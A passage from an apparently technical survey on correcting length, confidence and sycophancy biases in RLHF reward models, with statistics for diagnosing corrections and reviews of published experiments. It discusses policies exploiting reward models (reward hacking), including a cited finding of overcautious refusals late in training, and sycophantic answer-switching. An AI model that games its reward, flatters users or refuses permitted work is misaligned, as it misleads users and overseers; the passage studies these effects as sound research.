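A small β has the same effect. If the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is 1/(2β²), so the required sample grows from about 3,000 at β = 0.25 to 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.1. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the variance of the average weight under the same assumption. At β = 0.25, the variance relative to the squared mean is about 9 million divided by n. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that variance calculations can greatly overestimate the number of samples needed, as this one does.

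A tester may not notice that a sample is too small, because in a sample without D all the weights are moderate and the estimate looks precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the usual check, estimating the variance from the same sample, has a high chance of passing at some sample size that does not depend on the two distributions. They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples and checking that it is below a threshold such as 1%. In a single sample of 500 without D, the share is 0.4%, which would also pass. Averaging over many samples would reveal D, but it requires drawing many more responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which one rare outcome has about half of the probability under the target distribution.

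Reweighting works best when no response can gain much probability. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses reweighting with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and finds the bias and variance manageable under realistic conditions. If the reference policy answers correctly one time in five, optimisation can raise the probability of any correct answer by a factor of at most five, and a modest sample contains many correct answers.

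Even a perfect estimate describes the exact solution, and training may produce a different policy. For example, training may stop long before it reaches a response like D. These weights would also describe the wrong policy for GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun showed, ignoring the clipping of updates, that GRPO's stationary policies do not multiply the reference probabilities by exp(score/β).

### What this means for benchmark rankings

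The theorem rules out using an audit score to certify that a correction has worked. However, four hand-picked reference policies cannot refute the weaker claim that a benchmark ranks reward models correctly on average.

Suppose that, in the proof's example, developers use many reference policies and σ averages zero across them, as it does in the audit set. With the same β, the correction raises accuracy from 69.6% to 75.0% but leaves the average true return unchanged. If developers rescale the corrected scores to the root mean square of the original scores, the average change becomes (√1.5 − 1)/β, or +0.056 at β = 4. With this rescaling, higher accuracy goes with a better policy on average as long as σ averages less than 0.22, although the true return still falls by 0.069 for the reference policy with σ = 1/2. In this example, a ranking by accuracy is useful on average if the scores have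 comparable sizes and the test responses resemble those of typical policies.

Experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* suggest that the resemblance matters a lot. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, supplied all the labels.

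| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward models rank in almost opposite orders on the two test sets. The models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy may not be the only reason, because their scores also varied less across the policy's responses.

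Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, after putting the models' outputs on a common scale. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but these did not carry over to the true reward. A developer could have ruled out that model from the benchmark alone. But the reward model that led to the highest true reward depended on the starting policy, consistent with their proof that different policies may need different reward models.

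## When does the diagnostic rule give the correct label?

A tester can identify which regime a correction falls into from the trained policies' responses, but not from a fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a simple rule always gives the correct regime if the tester knows how the policy behaves before and after the correction. The proof is short because the rule calculates the quantities that define the regimes. Those quantities are hard to obtain, and with samples of ordinary size the label is often wrong.

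### The rule

To apply the rule, a tester takes five steps:

1. Train one policy on the original reward model and another on the corrected one, starting from the same reference policy with the same β.
2. Sample responses from both policies to the same prompts.
3. Estimate the true reward of every response. The average after the correction minus the average before it is ΔJ.
4. Do the same for each spurious feature that the correction did not target, which gives the drifts Δj.
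5. Look up the label in the earlier table of regimes, using the sign of ΔJ and whether any drift differs from zero.

Suppose a length correction raises accuracy from 60% to 64%, leaves the share of flattering answers at 20%, and raises average stated confidence from 0.70 to 0.78. The rule labels this a contaminated success. The label would be the same if confidence had fallen to 0.62, because the direction of drift doesn't affect it.

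To prove the theorem, Lamparth and colleagues only need to check that the averages are finite and that the cases do not overlap. A tester needs only enough information to determine ΔJ and the drifts, which reweighted samples from the reference policy can provide when they are reliable. Lamparth and colleagues do not claim that the tester needs the full distribution of responses.

The theorem describes the exact solution of the training problem, but its proof does not depend on how the two policies were produced. Testers can therefore also apply the rule to policies from PPO, GRPO or best-of-N, but the label then describes those policies, not the exact solution.

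### What the tester has to know

The rule requires a list of spurious features, and developers cannot determine from preference data which features belong on it. Lamparth and colleagues reply that a developer who corrects for a feature has already declared it spurious. That classifies the targeted feature, but the drift test depends on how the other features are classified. If a developer wrongly lists useful formatting as spurious, the rule mislabels a correction that improves both formatting and accuracy as a contaminated success.

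The features must also be able to vary separately. Suppose the list contains the number of words and the number of tokens, and each word takes about 1.3 tokens. A correction that shortens answers from 300 to 200 words also cuts them from 390 to 260 tokens. The rule treats the drop in tokens as off-target drift, so no effective length correction could be labelled a clean success. If one count is an exact multiple of the other, the regression has no unique solution, and the standard correction is undefined.

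Even a correct list of spurious features may not apply to the trained policies, because the definition of a spurious feature refers to the audit distribution. Suppose all audit answers have fewer than 400 words and length does not affect the true reward in that range, so length is spurious. If a correction for confidence leads the policy to write 1,000-word answers that readers abandon halfway, the true return falls and length drifts, so the label is harmful substitution. If the tester had classified length on the policy's own answers, length would be relevant and the same measurements would give the label overcorrection. The rule's label is still correct by definition, since the regimes use the audit classification, but the developer may choose the wrong remedy because of it. Testers can reduce this risk by checking how changes in length affect the true reward of the trained policies' answers.

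Measuring the true reward is harder still, because experts may disagree about it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate identical responses. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that the consistent differences between them came from incompatible clinical frameworks, so collecting more ratings would not resolve them.

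Testers often use a language model as the judge, and its errors matter most when the reward model shares them. Suppose the judge's score is R + κφ, where φ is a spurious feature and κ is the weight the judge gives it. The tester then measures

estimated ΔJ = ΔJ + κ · (change in the average of φ).

A judge that favours long answers can make a good length correction look harmful. In the earlier example with normally distributed features and β = 4, the successful correction lowers average length by 0.25 and raises the true return by 0.125. With κ = 0.6, the judge's score changes by 0.125 − 0.15 = −0.025, so the rule wrongly labels the correction as overcorrection.

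The rule can miss harmful substitution when the judge favours confident answers. In the same example, with ρ = −0.5 and σ = 0.2, the correction raises confidence by 0.125 and lowers the true return by 0.05. If the judge gives confidence a weight of 0.5, its score rises by 0.0125, so the rule labels the result a contaminated success instead of harmful substitution. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend a judge whose criteria are independent of the reward being optimised. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with rubrics showed that using a stronger model with the same criteria is not enough.

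The remaining condition is that all averages are finite. Lamparth and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that scores and features are bounded on the reference policy's responses. In practice, a token limit bounds the length of every response. A finite average can still be hard to estimate if it depends on responses too rare to appear in most samples.

### Error bands and false alarms

The margin within which Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero is normally an error band:

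ε = z · (standard error of the difference).

For the usual 5% level, z is 1.96. A drift counts only if its absolute value exceeds its band. The true return counts as higher only if ΔJ exceeds its band, and as lower only if ΔJ is below minus the band. If confidence drifts by 0.03 with a standard error of 0.02, the band is 0.039, so the drift does not count. A band of one standard error would be too narrow, since random variation alone exceeds it about 32% of the time.

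Each additional feature adds another chance of a false alarm. If a correction causes no drift in five independent features and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%.

A false alarm changes the label from success to contaminated success, from no effect to neutral substitution, or from overcorrection to harmful substitution. Lamparth and colleagues leave the bands uncorrected because they would rather report a substitution that did not happen than miss a real one.

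Even a true success often gets the wrong label. If the tester has an 80% chance of detecting the rise in true return, and the errors are independent, the chance of the correct label is 0.8 × 0.774, or 62%. An improvement that stays within its band counts as ΔJ = 0, so a small real gain can be labelled "no effect" or "neutral substitution".

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. Testing each of five features at the 1% level lowers the chance of any false alarm to 4.9%. It also widens the band, with z = 2.58, so detecting a given drift 80% of the time takes about 49% more responses. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers Holm's method, which controls the same error rate but misses fewer real differences. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms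 among the reported differences.

### How many responses and training runs?

The standard error of a difference between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. For an accuracy near 50%, the squared standard error with n answers is 0.25/n. To estimate the difference between two such accuracies to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs

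1.96 · √(0.5/n) = 0.02, which gives n ≈ 4,800 independent answers per policy.

A sample of this size detects a true 2-point difference only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To detect the difference 80% of the time, the tester needs about 9,800 answers per policy.

Asking both policies the same questions helps, because the differences in difficulty partly cancel. Miller's formula for this design is

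n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and K is the number of answers per question from each policy. ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two policies' chances of answering correctly. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much repeated answers to the same question vary. Suppose those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.9 between the policies, which is plausible for two policies trained from the same reference. A difference of 2 points then requires:

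| Design | Questions | Answers per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each policy, one answer each | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| Same questions, ten answers each | 980 | 9,800 |

If labels are expensive, it is better to collect one answer to each of many questions. Several answers per question work well if questions are scarce or if the tester can measure a feature such as length automatically. The tester must then average over the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent.

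Related questions cause the same problem. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Software can miss such clustering. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes weakly clustered data for which a mixed model, a common tool for grouped data, estimated the variation between groups as zero.

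All these numbers describe two particular policies. To claim that the correction caused a difference, a tester also needs several training runs, because the same settings can produce quite different policies. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty, four runs with the strongest penalty had an average accuracy of 41% on 1,000 factual questions. The 95% interval, which includes the variation between runs, was 29% to 52%. If it included only the uncertainty from sampling the questions, it would be about 38% to 44%. With this much variation between runs, a tester would need about 130 runs to estimate the average to within 2 points. Four runs were enough to detect the fall in accuracy in that experiment because it was large, from 56% to 41%.

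### Why a non-significant drift is not zero drift

Because of the error bands, a tester who samples fewer responses is more likely to miss real drift and report that a correction worked. If a correction shifts a feature by 0.2 standard deviations, the tester has an 83% chance of reporting no drift with 50 responses per policy, but a less than 1% chance with 1,000. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* notes that failing to find a significant difference is not evidence that no difference exists.

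An equivalence test provides the missing evidence. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. The tester chooses the smallest drift that would matter, m, then tests whether the data rule out both a drift of m or more and a drift of −m or less. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m.

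The estimated drift in confidence is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.02, and this example treats drifts below 0.05 as negligible. The 90% interval runs from −0.003 to 0.063, so it includes both zero and drifts large enough to matter. The correct label is therefore "undetermined", which the taxonomy lacks. With four times as many responses and the same estimate, the interval shrinks to 0.014–0.046, and the tester can call the drift negligible. But the error-band rule would now report a drift, because 0.03 exceeds the new band of 0.020.

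This kind of evidence takes more data. If the true drift is zero and m is 0.1 standard deviations, an equivalence test needs about 1,700 responses per policy to pass 80% of the time. The label "clean success" requires all five features to pass, which takes about 2,700 responses per policy for the same 80% chance if the features are independent. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because if any feature drifts by m or more, its own test wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. The label "no effect" also needs an equivalence test for ΔJ.

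### Separating the two causes of overcorrection

If a correction lowered the true return, the partial-correction test shows whether it was too strong. Lamparth and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of ΔJ against the fraction c of the correction applied, with β fixed.

The responses of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward give a first indication without further training. By the formula for small changes derived earlier, the true return initially changes with c at the rate

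−gᵢ · Cov(φᵢ, R)/β,

where the covariance describes that policy's responses to the same prompt. If the reward model favours length and longer answers have lower true reward among these responses, a small correction must help.

In the earlier example with three answers of length 0, 1 and 2, the uncorrected policy gives them with probabilities 0.2%, 4.7% and 95.0%. The covariance is −0.020, so the true return initially rises as the correction increases from zero. Under the reference policy, which gives the three answers equally often, the covariance is +0.17, so a tester who used its responses would have concluded that the true return initially falls. A larger correction can still help when the covariance is positive, so calculating the covariance cannot replace testing the full set of partial corrections.

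Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, varied a length correction in a similar way. They trained policies on mathematics problems with a frozen critic, a network that predicts whether an answer will be correct, as the reward model. The critic gave longer answers lower scores, even among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong. They estimated a curve for this effect and subtracted none of it, all of it, or a version that stopped changing beyond a certain length. They tested the policies on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

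| Length correction | Change in answer length | Best accuracy during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Partial, weaker | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Partial, stronger | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Full | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The partial correction gave the highest final accuracy, so by that measure the full correction was too strong. But the full correction had by far the highest peak accuracy during training. The conclusion therefore depends on when training stops, and Li and colleagues stopped the four runs after different numbers of steps, between 87 and 257. They also used no KL penalty, so the theory gives no fixed optimum at which to compare the policies. Each setting had only one run, and the final scores with no correction and with the full correction differ by about two answers out of 240.

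### Checking "no effect" and sensitivity to the audit set

When a correction is labelled "no effect", the KL divergence between the two trained policies shows whether the policy changed. To estimate it, a tester samples responses from the corrected policy and averages log[π′(y|x)/π(y|x)], where π′ is the corrected policy and π the original one. This requires both policies' probabilities for each response, but no labels. In the "no effect" row of the earlier example, the divergence is 1/32, or about 0.031, because the correction made answers shorter.

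Two training runs with the same reward model but different random seeds also produce policies with a positive divergence. A tester should therefore compare the estimate with the divergence between two uncorrected runs.

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing for sensitivity to the audit set (R4) by comparing the labels of corrections built on different audit sets. The definition of R4 covers every possible pair of audit sets, so even if the labels agree, an untested set might give a different result.

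When labels are noisy, a disagreement between two tests is weak evidence that their audit sets led to different corrections. In the earlier example of a true success that receives the correct label 62% of the time, two tests with independent samples would give different labels in 56% of cases, even if the corrections were identical. A more reliable test would estimate how much the two corrected policies differ in true return and in each feature, with error bands for those differences.

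### What carries over to DPO

The rule applies to DPO without modification because it needs only two policies and finite averages. For the same reason, it covers corrections that change the DPO loss or the preference data, even though Lamparth and colleagues did not extend the insufficiency theorem to those corrections. It also covers methods such as SimPO, which drops the reference policy from the loss.

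Other parts of the framework assume that the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is bounded and can be corrected directly. This assumption fails if training drives a response's probability towards zero while the reference policy still produces that response, because the logarithm then has no lower bound. When the assumption holds, a tester can subtract a feature's contribution from the implicit reward and use the same regimes as for an explicit reward model. The tester should first centre the reward within each prompt, because a DPO policy determines it only up to a per-prompt constant.

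R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, lies between these cases. Its ideal solution is the policy optimal for the implicit reward minus a fixed amount per unit of length, which has the same form as a length penalty on an explicit reward model. But R-DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and may not reach that solution. A tester can still run a version of the partial-correction test by retraining with several penalty strengths. The audit-set test does not apply directly, because the developer chooses the penalty without using an audit set to estimate reliance on length.

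### What the averages leave out

The rule compares only averages, so it can miss other changes in behaviour. Suppose a policy states a confidence of 0.7 in every answer before the correction, and afterwards states 0.5 in half its answers and 0.9 in the rest. The average is still 0.7, so the drift is zero. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit because the biases they study, mainly in length, confidence and sycophancy, show up in averages. A tester can detect this change by also tracking the average square of the stated confidence, which rises from 0.49 to 0.53.

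To check whether confidence still matches correctness, the tester has to compare confidence on correct and incorrect answers. Tracking squared confidence is not enough. For example, a policy that is right half the time might state 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. If a correction reversed the two, the stated confidence would mislead users, but accuracy, average confidence and the spread of confidence would all stay the same.

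The rule checks only the features on its list. If a length correction leads the policy to fill its answers with invented quotations, and the list covers only confidence and sycophancy, the rule can label the correction a clean success as long as the measured true reward rises. Automated searches for reward model biases can suggest more features, but testers have to measure those features again on the trained policies' responses. A longer list also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction brings that chance back below 5%, but detecting a given drift then takes nearly twice as many responses as with a single feature. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to claim only "no substitution within the measured panel", however long the list is.

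## Do published bias corrections survive optimisation?

Some published bias corrections survive optimisation, as far as anyone has measured. Several improve the policies trained with them, while others make the results worse for some reward models. None of the 30 papers that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed shows that its correction left the other spurious features unchanged.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

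Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

r′ = r − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8, so at the strongest setting 100 extra tokens lower the score by 8 points. This penalty has the same form as the standard correction, except that they chose the coefficient instead of estimating the reward model's reliance on length. They ran each setting with four random seeds for 600 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

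They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, each policy also stated the probability that its answer was correct. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated probability than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated probabilities are uninformative.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
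|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The changes in confidence, TriviaQA accuracy and AUROC were statistically significant at λ = 8 but only at or near the significance threshold at λ = 4. Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as a spurious feature, so the result at λ = 8 counts as a harmful substitution.

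The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15. Confidence rose by only 0.04, although they describe the policy as overconfident.

### Did rising confidence cause the fall in accuracy?

The experiment does not settle this question, because the label requires only that both changes occur. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models give hedged answers lower scores and that a length penalty removes the hedging. But stating a higher probability does not make an answer wrong, and a length penalty could lower accuracy in other ways.

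A policy trained to write less might commit to an answer before working it out. MMLU would not show this, because its answers are single letters. The published lengths come from general chat prompts, so they do not show whether the TriviaQA answers became shorter.

The penalty may also have outweighed the reward model's score. GRPO normalises the total reward, so a large penalty reduces the score's influence. The policy would then learn mainly to write short responses, along with any other features that short responses tend to have.

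Refusals are a third possible cause. Lamparth and colleagues did not count them but consider them an unlikely cause, partly because the grader compared answers with reference answers. However, such a grader would mark a refusal wrong, so refusals would lower accuracy. The rise in average confidence is better evidence against refusals, since a policy that refuses to answer would be unlikely to report high confidence.

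Three control experiments could separate these explanations:

- Ask the original model for equally short answers, without any training. If its accuracy falls as much, brevity alone is enough.
- Train with the length penalty but without the reward model. If accuracy still falls, the reward model's preference for confident answers is not needed to explain the loss.
- Penalise length and stated confidence together. If confidence then stays at 0.80 and accuracy recovers, the loss probably depends on confidence.

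Lamparth and colleagues suggest regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence within each prompt, holding length fixed. That would show whether the policy had an incentive to sound confident, but not whether following that incentive lowered its accuracy. Their result also comes from one combination of policy, reward model and training prompts.

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a different problem after applying the same kind of penalty. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using PPO, a fixed length penalty and a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policies' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the remaining reward hacking took the form of overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often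 they occurred with and without the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that reward hacking can continue despite a length penalty, but not that the penalty caused the refusals.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

A fixed penalty needs a coefficient, and the right one differs between reward models because their scores have different scales. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length, and that long and short responses are equally good on average. The average score at each length then gives the bias, up to a constant. They estimate this average with locally weighted regression, also known as LOESS:

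1. For a response of a given length, take the share of all scored responses that are closest to it in length.
2. Fit a straight line of score against length to them, with more weight on the closest ones.
3. Repeat the fit several times with less weight on responses far from the line, which limits the influence of outliers.
4. Subtract the line's value at that length from the response's score.

Suppose responses of 500 characters score 2.0 on average and responses of 2,000 characters score 3.5. Subtracting these averages corrects a short response's score from 2.4 to 0.4 and a long one's from 3.6 to 0.1, so the short response now ranks higher.

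The method can remove real quality differences from the scores when its main assumption fails. In data set A from the earlier example, the shorter answers make one correct point and the longer ones make three, so a perfect reward model would score them 1 and 3. With a narrow enough window, LOESS would subtract exactly these values and give every answer a score of zero.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless report clear gains. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised the average RewardBench score by about 3 points, and the largest loss for any model was about 1 point. They also used corrected scores from two reward models to choose DPO training pairs for two language models. Compared with DPO on the original scores, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, statistically adjusted for length, was about 9.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and 7 points higher for Gemma 2 9B.

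A simple penalty of 0.001 points per character achieved much of this gain. In one configuration, the win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with LOESS. DPO lowered the average result on eight other benchmarks, and both corrections made the drop smaller. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the policies became more confident or sycophantic.

### Removing a direction from the internal state

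Fein and colleagues change the reward model's internal state instead of its score. They record the state at the end of many long correct answers and many concise correct answers to the same mathematics problems. Subtracting the concise average from the long one and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction p, called a linear probe. They then remove the part of each new state h that lies along this direction:

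h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, the correction completely removes the component of the internal state h along the direction p. If h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4). If the final layer weights the two coordinates by 0.5 and 1, the score falls from 5.5 to 4. Two responses of equal length can receive different corrections, because the correction depends on the internal state and not on word count.

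The probe narrowed the gap between the reward models' accuracy on concise correct answers and on padded ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The rank correlation between reward and length there dropped from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa reward model, but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. The latter model had penalised long answers in the mathematics data, and the probe weakened that penalty, so the higher correlation does not mean the correction failed.

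The same method worked poorly for sycophancy. When one Skywork reward model was tested on a set of reasoning questions, removing the direction for agreement reduced how often it switched from a correct answer to a user's wrong suggestion, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced switches from a wrong answer to a user's correct suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user is too entangled with useful information for a single direction to separate them.

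The strength of the correction also mattered. In a related experiment, they removed directions associated with stated confidence and measured how well the reward model's preferred confidence level matched the correctness of its answers. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 without a correction to 0.39 at α = 1, but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it was 0.35 both without a correction and at α = 0.5, but fell to 0.13 at α = 1.

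### Both length corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues compared the LOESS and probe corrections on five reward models. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the one each reward model scored highest, before and after correction. The KL divergence is at most 3.2, so this is mild optimisation. They fitted the corrections on separate prompts and tested them on 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 school mathematics problems.

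In the table below, a win rate above 50% means that the judge preferred the corrected reward model's choices to the original's, after adjustment for length. The correlations are between score and length within each AlpacaEval prompt.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After LOESS | After probe | Win rate, LOESS | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
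| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Six of the ten combinations improved significantly, three got worse and one did not change measurably. LOESS helped two reward models and harmed two, while the probe helped four and harmed one.

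On the mathematics problems, LOESS lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because the AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The probe raised the average to 62.8%, almost entirely because DeBERTa's accuracy rose by 3.6 points. For the other four reward models, the probe changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

LOESS, the correction mentioned earlier, cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But within AlpacaEval prompts, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. It also rose on the mathematics problems, from 0.076 to 0.096, where all five correlations were positive after the correction.

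A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let b be the slope of score against length across prompt averages, and w the slope among responses to the same prompt. Let V_b and V_w be the variances of length between and within prompts. A straight line fitted to the pooled data has the slope

(b·V_b + w·V_w)/(V_b + V_w).

Subtracting this line from the scores leaves a within-prompt slope of

(w − b) · V_b/(V_b + V_w).

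Suppose the two variances are equal, b is 3 points per 1,000 characters and w is 1. The pooled slope is 2, so the correction subtracts 2 from the within-prompt slope, changing it from +1 to −1. After the correction, the pooled slope is zero, but best-of-N sampling favours short responses as strongly as it previously favoured long ones.

The sign of the remaining slope depends on whether w or b is larger. In mathematics, hard problems may lead to long answers with low scores, making b negative and the remaining slope positive. This could explain why LOESS left mostly negative correlations on AlpacaEval and positive ones in mathematics.

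A small correlation within prompts does not guarantee a good outcome either. The probe brought the AllenAI model's correlation close to zero, but that combination had the lowest win rate of all ten. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's choices improved slightly with LOESS, even though LOESS gave it the strongest preference for short answers in the table.

The comparison gives the probe two advantages over the LOESS correction. Lamparth and colleagues built the probe from the longest and shortest responses to the same prompt, but fitted the LOESS curve to all prompts together. Subtracting each prompt's averages before fitting the curve might remove the first advantage. Lamparth and colleagues also left the strength of the LOESS correction at 1, although Huang and colleagues had found that a value near 1.4 worked best on RewardBench. The comparison isn't independent evidence for the probe, since three of the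 people who ran it also worked on *One Bias After Another*, which introduced the probe and reports the same results.

The win rates are also an imperfect measure of true reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which one model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long the model was told to make its answers. The three losses on AlpacaEval were between 1.3 and 3.8 points, so a change in length could account for part of them. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses, so the six improvements could be clean or contaminated successes, and the three losses could be overcorrection or harmful substitution.

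### Is length linked to sycophancy?

Whether a length correction changes sycophancy depends on how length and sycophancy vary together in a policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues measured this in existing data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model had labelled whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour, and 39% did.

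Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the prompt and the model that wrote them (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). Without adjusting for the prompt, the difference was 73.3 characters. The models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post, and lenient verdicts were not reliably associated with the length of the full response. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on only 72% of responses.

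If the same negative relationship holds within a policy's responses to each prompt, the formula for small corrections predicts that removing a reward for length will make the policy more sycophantic. The GRPO experiment did not confirm this prediction, as the share of correct answers abandoned under pressure showed no consistent trend. However, abandoning a correct answer is different from endorsing a user's conduct, and the original model already gave way in 65% of cases, which left less room for an increase.

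Lamparth and colleagues cite contrary evidence from *Adversarial Reward Auditing* by Beigi and colleagues (2026), in which optimising a policy to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity also increased the other. The sign of the relationship probably depends on the kind of sycophancy, because endorsing someone's conduct tends to take fewer words than criticising it, whereas flattery may add words.

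### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning through changes to reward models, training data or DPO losses. They asked whether each paper had measured how its correction affected the resulting policy's true reward and the other spurious features.

| Finding | Papers | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 | Overcorrection or harmful substitution in that setting |
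| True reward rose, but the other features were not fully measured | 12 | Clean success, contaminated success or undetected harmful substitution |
| No measurement isolates the effect on the policy's true reward | 13 | Undetermined |

No paper had the evidence needed to certify a clean success, but the twelve papers in the second row all report better policies, and some of these may be clean successes. Lamparth and colleagues still list harmful substitution as a possibility because a single measure can miss a loss. In their GRPO experiment, MMLU accuracy held steady while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points.

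The two standards are also unequal, because one bad setting puts a paper in the first row, while certification requires evidence about every listed feature. The new best-of-64 results therefore put the probe and LOESS papers in the first row, even though the probe improved four of five reward models and all three of Huang and colleagues' own experiments were favourable.

Two of the other papers in that row tested the same correction, which balances the training data so that the preferred response is no longer usually the longer one. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2024), balancing cut a reward model's accuracy on one dataset from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Policies trained with balanced reward models were preferred to ordinary PPO in 44% of comparisons on a second dataset and 57% on a third. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu and colleagues, 2025), a judge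 preferred the policy trained on balanced data in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 45%. The balanced policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before PPO, which suggests that balancing had overcorrected for length.

The fifth paper, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park and colleagues, 2024), introduced R-DPO. At one KL coefficient, its length penalty lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45%. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that the drop is statistically significant, while Park and colleagues say it is not. Each setting had only one training run.

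### Corrections that held up

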